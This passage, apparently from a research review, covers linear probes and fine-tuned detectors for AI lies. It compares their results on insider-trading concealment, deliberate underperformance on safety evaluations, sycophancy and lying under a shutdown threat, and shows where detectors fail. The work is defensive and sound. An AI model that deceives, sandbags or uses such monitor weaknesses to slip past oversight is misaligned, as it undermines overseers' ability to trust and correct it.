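$$x' = x - \frac{w^T x}{w^T w}\, w$$

After this step, $w$ gives every text the same score, so the next probe has to use something else. The stratified version applies the procedure to progressively smaller groups of domains:

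1. Train a probe on all the domains together, save its direction and remove it from every activation. Do this five times. The saved directions are the domain-general ones.
2. Repeat on groups of similar domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional claims, to find directions that only those domains share.
3. Train probes on each remaining domain separately. These directions are the domain-specific ones.

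The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later ones also did well across domains. The specific directions from the third step worked on their own domain but were near chance on most others. Ying and colleagues infer that general and specific directions coexist. They chose how many directions to remove at each stage, and the paper is inconsistent about how many were removed before the third step, with about 14 in the main text and 21 in the appendix.

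In this procedure, each general direction comes from a probe trained on all the domains, so it may combine separate features from different domains rather than capture one they share. If each domain had a single truth direction perpendicular to the others, as in the example with $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the probe $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$ would look general, but after its removal no second direction would work for all three domains. Ying and colleagues found several general directions, so their data don't fit this example. But if every domain had several truth features of its own, each round could combine a new set of them, and several "general" directions would appear even though no feature was common to all domains.

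The second method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. It changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting a chosen label. For a true/false label, this means making the average true and average false activations equal. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time from all the activations, retrained the probes on every domain and tested them again.

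The erased type fell to chance, as it should. The other types stayed perfectly separable, so each has truth information that the erased type lacks. Transfer between them became selective, with probes that had worked on several domains still working on some and failing completely on others. An invented example with features $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ shows how this can happen. Suppose, as in Ying and colleagues' simplified account, that erasing a domain removes every feature it uses:

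| Domain | Features that track truth | Features left after erasing domain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, $b$ | none |
| 2 | $a$, $c$ | $c$ |
| 3 | $b$, $c$ | $c$ |
| 4 | $a$, $e$ | $e$ |

Before the erasure, a probe trained on domain 2 works on all the others, because domain 2 shares at least one feature with each. After the erasure, it still works on domain 3 but fails on domain 4. Before the erasure, the probe $a + b + c + e$ separates true from false statements in all four domains, although no single feature appears in all of them. It would also work on a new domain that used $a$, but not on one that used only a feature outside this sum.

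Ying and colleagues tried to estimate the extent of this overlap. They assumed that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of its reliance on each feature it shares with the test domain, then looked for the sparsest set of shared features that could reproduce their results. The largest features in that set were shared by groups of three to six domains. They regard this as mathematical confirmation of their hypothesis, but the result depends on the additive assumption, and other sets of features might fit about as well. The selective failures after erasure are more direct evidence.

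### Whether the model uses the general direction

If a truth direction influences what the model writes, changing the activations along it should change the answers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* gives indirect evidence that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism. On Natural Questions, 47 of the 72 most important attention heads for sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B were also among the 72 most important for lying, 46 times the overlap expected by chance. But shared heads don't establish a shared direction, because one head can write different information in different contexts.

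Ying and colleagues tested the directions themselves on Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave them:

$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a^+$ the correct answer and $a^-$ the wrong one. They then added a multiple of one truth direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured the change in this difference. A positive change means the model favored the correct answer more strongly.

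| Direction added | Average change | Change on the 10% of questions where the model most favored the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific (14 directions) | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| Domain-general | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

The specific directions mostly worked by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that joint probes may find combinations of specific directions, and that only the specific directions influence the model's output. If so, general directions would be suitable for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

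The effects are small. A change of +0.05 multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, so a ratio of 10 becomes 10.5. A change of −0.07 would lower a ratio of 10 to 9.3. Where the model initially favored the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect.

The test also favored the specific directions, because its questions were factual and most of those directions came from factual datasets, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would also steer the model on other tasks, such as sycophantic replies, where the general direction might do better than one fitted to facts. The experiment shows that this general direction doesn't improve factual answers, but it doesn't show that the model never uses it.

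Ying and colleagues found one direction that separates true from false in all the domains they collected, including some where a probe trained on one doesn't transfer to another. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six tasks doesn't produce a reliable probe for a seventh. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns domains in the training set and the second a domain outside it. Neither shows whether the model uses a general representation of truth. Stronger evidence that it does would come from fitting a direction without any data from one domain, then showing that it correctly classifies that domain's texts and that intervening along it changes the model's answers there in the expected way.

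## Probes trained on several kinds of lie and tested on others

Testing on a domain left out of training matters most for lie detection, because nobody can collect every kind of lie in advance. Since 2025, several groups have trained detectors on some kinds of lie and tested them on others. The results range from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and researchers disagree about whether to train one detector on many kinds of lie or a separate one for each kind.

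### Lies the model writes itself

The model read most of the statements in the earlier experiments without asserting them, so the false ones among these weren't lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, under which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. The model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

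Labelling a lie therefore means comparing two conversations. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a model that plays chess "above 1800 ELO". In one conversation, the model finds the move that leads to mate in two. In the other, the prompt threatens it with permanent shutdown if its rating passes 1200. It picks a different move on the same board and stands by it when the user asks whether it was the best one.

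Text is on-policy if the model generated it and off-policy if a researcher wrote it and inserted it as the model's reply. A probe trained on off-policy lies may learn features that the model's own lies lack, such as how improbable the inserted sentence is. Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe on off-policy statements and another on 3,285 replies that Llama-3.3-70B wrote, about half of them lies. Across five sets of lies, the off-policy probe had an average AUROC of 0.778 and the on-policy probe 0.878. The two training sets also differ in content, so the gain may not come entirely from using the model's own lies.

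### Two small training sets

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested two training sets for probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. The other consists of replies to simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive or to tell the truth.

In the first set, the same factual statement follows both instructions. The probe skips the last five tokens, so it might cover "The blue whale is the" but not "largest". Up to that point, the two replies are identical and only the instruction before them differs. The training label therefore records whether the model was told to deceive, not whether the statement is true.

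The tests were much more realistic. The model concealed insider trading in one and deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations in another. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this not good enough for a robust defence.

Probes trained on similar data did much worse on a smaller model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B and got an AUROC of 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and an average of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Model size may explain part of the gap, but the data and the way of averaging over tokens also differed.

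### Failures on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four models it tests. Its standard probe is trained on the honest and dishonest instruction pairs and reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way but at layer 40, the middle of the network.

| Kind of lie | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
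|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a claim in a game | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Following an instruction to deceive | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Answering wrongly to prevent harm | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Average | 0.682 | 0.778 |

The probes do well on the lies that most resemble their training data. Moving them to layer 40 fixes their failure on denied knowledge but makes them fail on insider trading, so a researcher who tested on only one of these datasets could confidently choose a layer where the probes fail on the other.

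The 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that flags every denial of knowledge would reach an AUROC of 0.916 without any probe. That rule would catch 90% of the lies in the dataset (125 of 139) and flag 7% of the honest replies (135 of 2,000). On the 190 replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the probe scored 0.779, only a little above the 0.733 that the top 2.5% of random directions reached. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary replies, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

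Al Zami and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test, as Azizian and colleagues did for question answering. They added the instruction pairs to the five datasets in the table, trained a probe on five of the six, and tested it on the sixth.

| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.983 |
| One other dataset | 0.732 |
| All five other datasets | 0.850 |

Pooling the training datasets closes almost half of the gap between a transferred probe and one trained on the target. Some of the gain may come from having more examples. The instruction pairs and the instructed-deception set are also similar, so training on one helps when the other is the test set.

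The gain from pooling was uneven. Without the denied-knowledge dataset, the pooled average rises from 0.850 to 0.915. If 0.915 is the average of the other five test scores, the pooled probe scored about 0.53 on denied knowledge (6 × 0.850 − 5 × 0.915). Probes trained on one other dataset averaged 0.58 there, so pooling apparently didn't help with the most unusual kind of lie. The activations do contain a usable signal, because a probe trained on examples of these lies scored 0.97.

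Al Zami and colleagues got better transfer without any labelled lies. They had Llama-3.3-70B play 12 deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and 13 honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction. This direction averaged 0.916 on the six sets. Its lead over the pooled probe disappeared when they left out denied knowledge, and on Qwen2.5-72B it did worse than probes trained on a single dataset.

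They then tested whether more varied role-play would help. The original 30 questions all ask for workplace advice. Adding 30 more of the same sort gave an average AUROC of 0.904 on the five sets of lies, while adding 30 from a more diverse collection typically gave 0.890. Using all 150 questions gave 0.881. More varied questions didn't improve the direction, perhaps because topic hadn't limited its transfer.

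### Detectors fine-tuned on half the lie types

Hopkins and colleagues published their study on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026. They built 12 settings in which open models lie on their own, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The settings cover five broad kinds of behaviour:

- contradicting facts the model states correctly under neutral prompting
- deliberately underperforming or denying an ability
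- giving a false explanation for an answer
- deceiving as part of a role
- agreeing with a user against its own stated belief

To get the false explanations, Hopkins and colleagues used worked examples to teach the model that a star marks the right answer, then put the star beside a wrong option. They counted the model as lying about its reasoning if it chose that option and gave a plausible reason without mentioning the star.

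Their detectors are versions of Gemma 3 fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied, not linear probes. They trained them on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. On the trained types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

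Training on a combination of datasets gave no better transfer than training on one type of lie, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Detectors transferred better between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on denials of the ability to draw pictures with text characters worked on the chess example, since both involve claims of inability, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost always missed deliberate underperformance.

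The labels may be part of the problem. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check them, about 25% changed. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in each class is wrong at random. A detector that recognises every lie perfectly would then rank a fraction $(1-e)^2$ of the labelled pairs correctly, tie on $2e(1-e)$ and reverse $e^2$, so its measured AUROC would be

$$(1-e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2e(1-e) = 1-e$$

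Systematic label errors explain the scores on held-out types better than random errors do. Random errors in 25% to 30% of the labels would produce exactly those scores, but they would also have limited the scores on trained types, where the detectors reached 0.95. If every agreement with the user is labeled a lie, a detector can learn that rule and do well on flattery without getting better at detecting other lies.

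Hopkins and colleagues suggest another reason, which applies less to linear probes. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, such as the star, in which case training it to report that cause can't work. A probe reads the activations directly, so it could in principle detect something the model can't report. Fine-tuning doesn't always transfer worse, though. After varied training, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better than their probes on unseen tasks.

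Hopkins and colleagues got the best results by simply asking a large model about lies. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Prompts that asked about "the assistant" in a transcript worked better than prompts that asked the model about its own lies.

### The instructions matter more than the facts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which part of a probe's training set-up matters most. They varied the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts that followed them, and the tokens and layer the probe read. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

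| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In the analysis, "training dataset" refers only to the set of facts, but the instructions are part of the training data too. The 12 sets of facts differed in subject and logical form, from comparisons to if-then statements, while the instructions determined what kind of dishonesty the probe saw. The result is therefore evidence that training data does matter, and that varying the kind of deception helps more than varying the topic.

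The percentages also depend on how widely each choice was varied. The instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery, while the only layers tried on Gemma were 20, 25 and 31. Liars' Bench shows that changing the layer can reverse a probe on a particular dataset, and averaging over datasets can hide such reversals.

Natarajan and colleagues then built a probe for each of 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on the ten datasets.

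| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest/dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best of the deception-type probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The paper concludes that deception varies too much for a universal detector. It recommends that an organisation decide which kind of deception it is concerned about, write instructions that match it, and test the probe on similar scenarios. The largest gain was on MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on one part of the benchmark from 0.374 to 0.697.

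The 0.797 overstates what a user could expect, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing its test results. On their smallest dataset, which has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, the best of 16 independent probes with no ability to detect deception would score about 0.64 by luck. Luck of this size can't explain the gain on MASK, which has about 200 examples, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

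Two further checks support matching, though weakly. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples of the target lies. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with 3 by chance, and beat the original instructions for 12. Several probes meant to detect different types gave nearly the same scores, which suggests the activations contain fewer distinct kinds of deception than the list of 16.

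Even the best matched probes did much worse than probes trained on the target data, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Describing the right kind of lie in an instruction is much less useful than training on examples of it.

### Choosing components instead of adding data

Pooling shrinks dataset-specific features by averaging over many datasets. In the ICML workshop paper *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead tried to remove these features from a single dataset. They used 231 role-play replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 172 of them deceptive, and tested on insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

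They first found the top 100 principal components of the training activations. A greedy search then added one component at a time, choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the target data, and stopped after 8 to 15 components. The probe's weights came only from the role-play data, but the search used target labels to choose components, so the result is an upper bound on what selection can achieve.

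For a version without target labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice, one of which contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Low-rated components often depended on explicit "yes" and "no" or on the subject matter.

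| Probe | Insider trading report | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play data already contained nearly everything needed to detect the other deceptions, but the ordinary probe put its weight on the wrong components. Choosing the same number of components by variance alone did far worse on both targets, so using fewer dimensions doesn't by itself explain the improvement. The label-free method worked well on insider trading but recovered only a quarter of the possible gain on underperformance.

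These results come from one model, one layer and one training set. On a third target, a follow-up question about the insider trading, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874 and selection made little difference. Yoo and Skapars didn't compare selection with adding more datasets, and the two could be combined.

### One broad detector or several matched ones

Natarajan and colleagues' evidence against a universal probe is weaker than it looks because their best single probe was trained on one pair of instructions rather than on all 16 kinds of deception together. A fair comparison would test a pooled probe and the matched probes on the same held-out datasets. Al Zami and colleagues' leave-one-out test comes closer to this, and in that test pooling raised the average from 0.732 to 0.850. Hopkins and colleagues found no gain from pooling, but they used fine-tuned models, noisier labels and a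 smaller language model.

Matched detectors also raise more false alarms when the type of lie is unknown and all of them have to be run. Suppose an organisation runs 16 probes, each of which flags 1% of honest replies. If their errors are independent, together the probes would flag about 15% of honest replies ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06%, so each would miss more lies. Several of Natarajan and colleagues' probes nearly duplicate one another, so the real figure would be lower than 15%, but the duplicates would also catch few additional lies.

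Varied training data helps most when it breaks a correlation between lying and something else in the data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that adding just four writing styles to the training data produced probes that worked on unseen styles. It also found that several probes worked better than a single direction across different domains, so training on varied styles doesn't ensure that a probe will work across kinds of deception.

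*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* is the clearest example. It uses false replies that Llama-3.3-70B wrote while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The persona test puts the model's honest answer and the character's false one after the same role instruction, so a probe can't use the instruction to tell them apart. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong one follows it. For example, when the instructions ask for square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

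| Training data | Persona test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Affirmative and negated facts, inserted as replies | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same on three topics, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The largest training set has the worst score on the compliance test, apparently because its honest replies shared a feature with obedient ones. The questions added in the last row make the false answer the obedient one, which removes the link between honesty and obedience. The perfect compliance score in that row is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training set to remove this link. The persona result is better evidence of generalization, and the same recipe scored 0.900 or above on two Gemma models.

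Other cues can still remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe trained on the model's answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests for other cues, but it scored 0.171 on the persona test.
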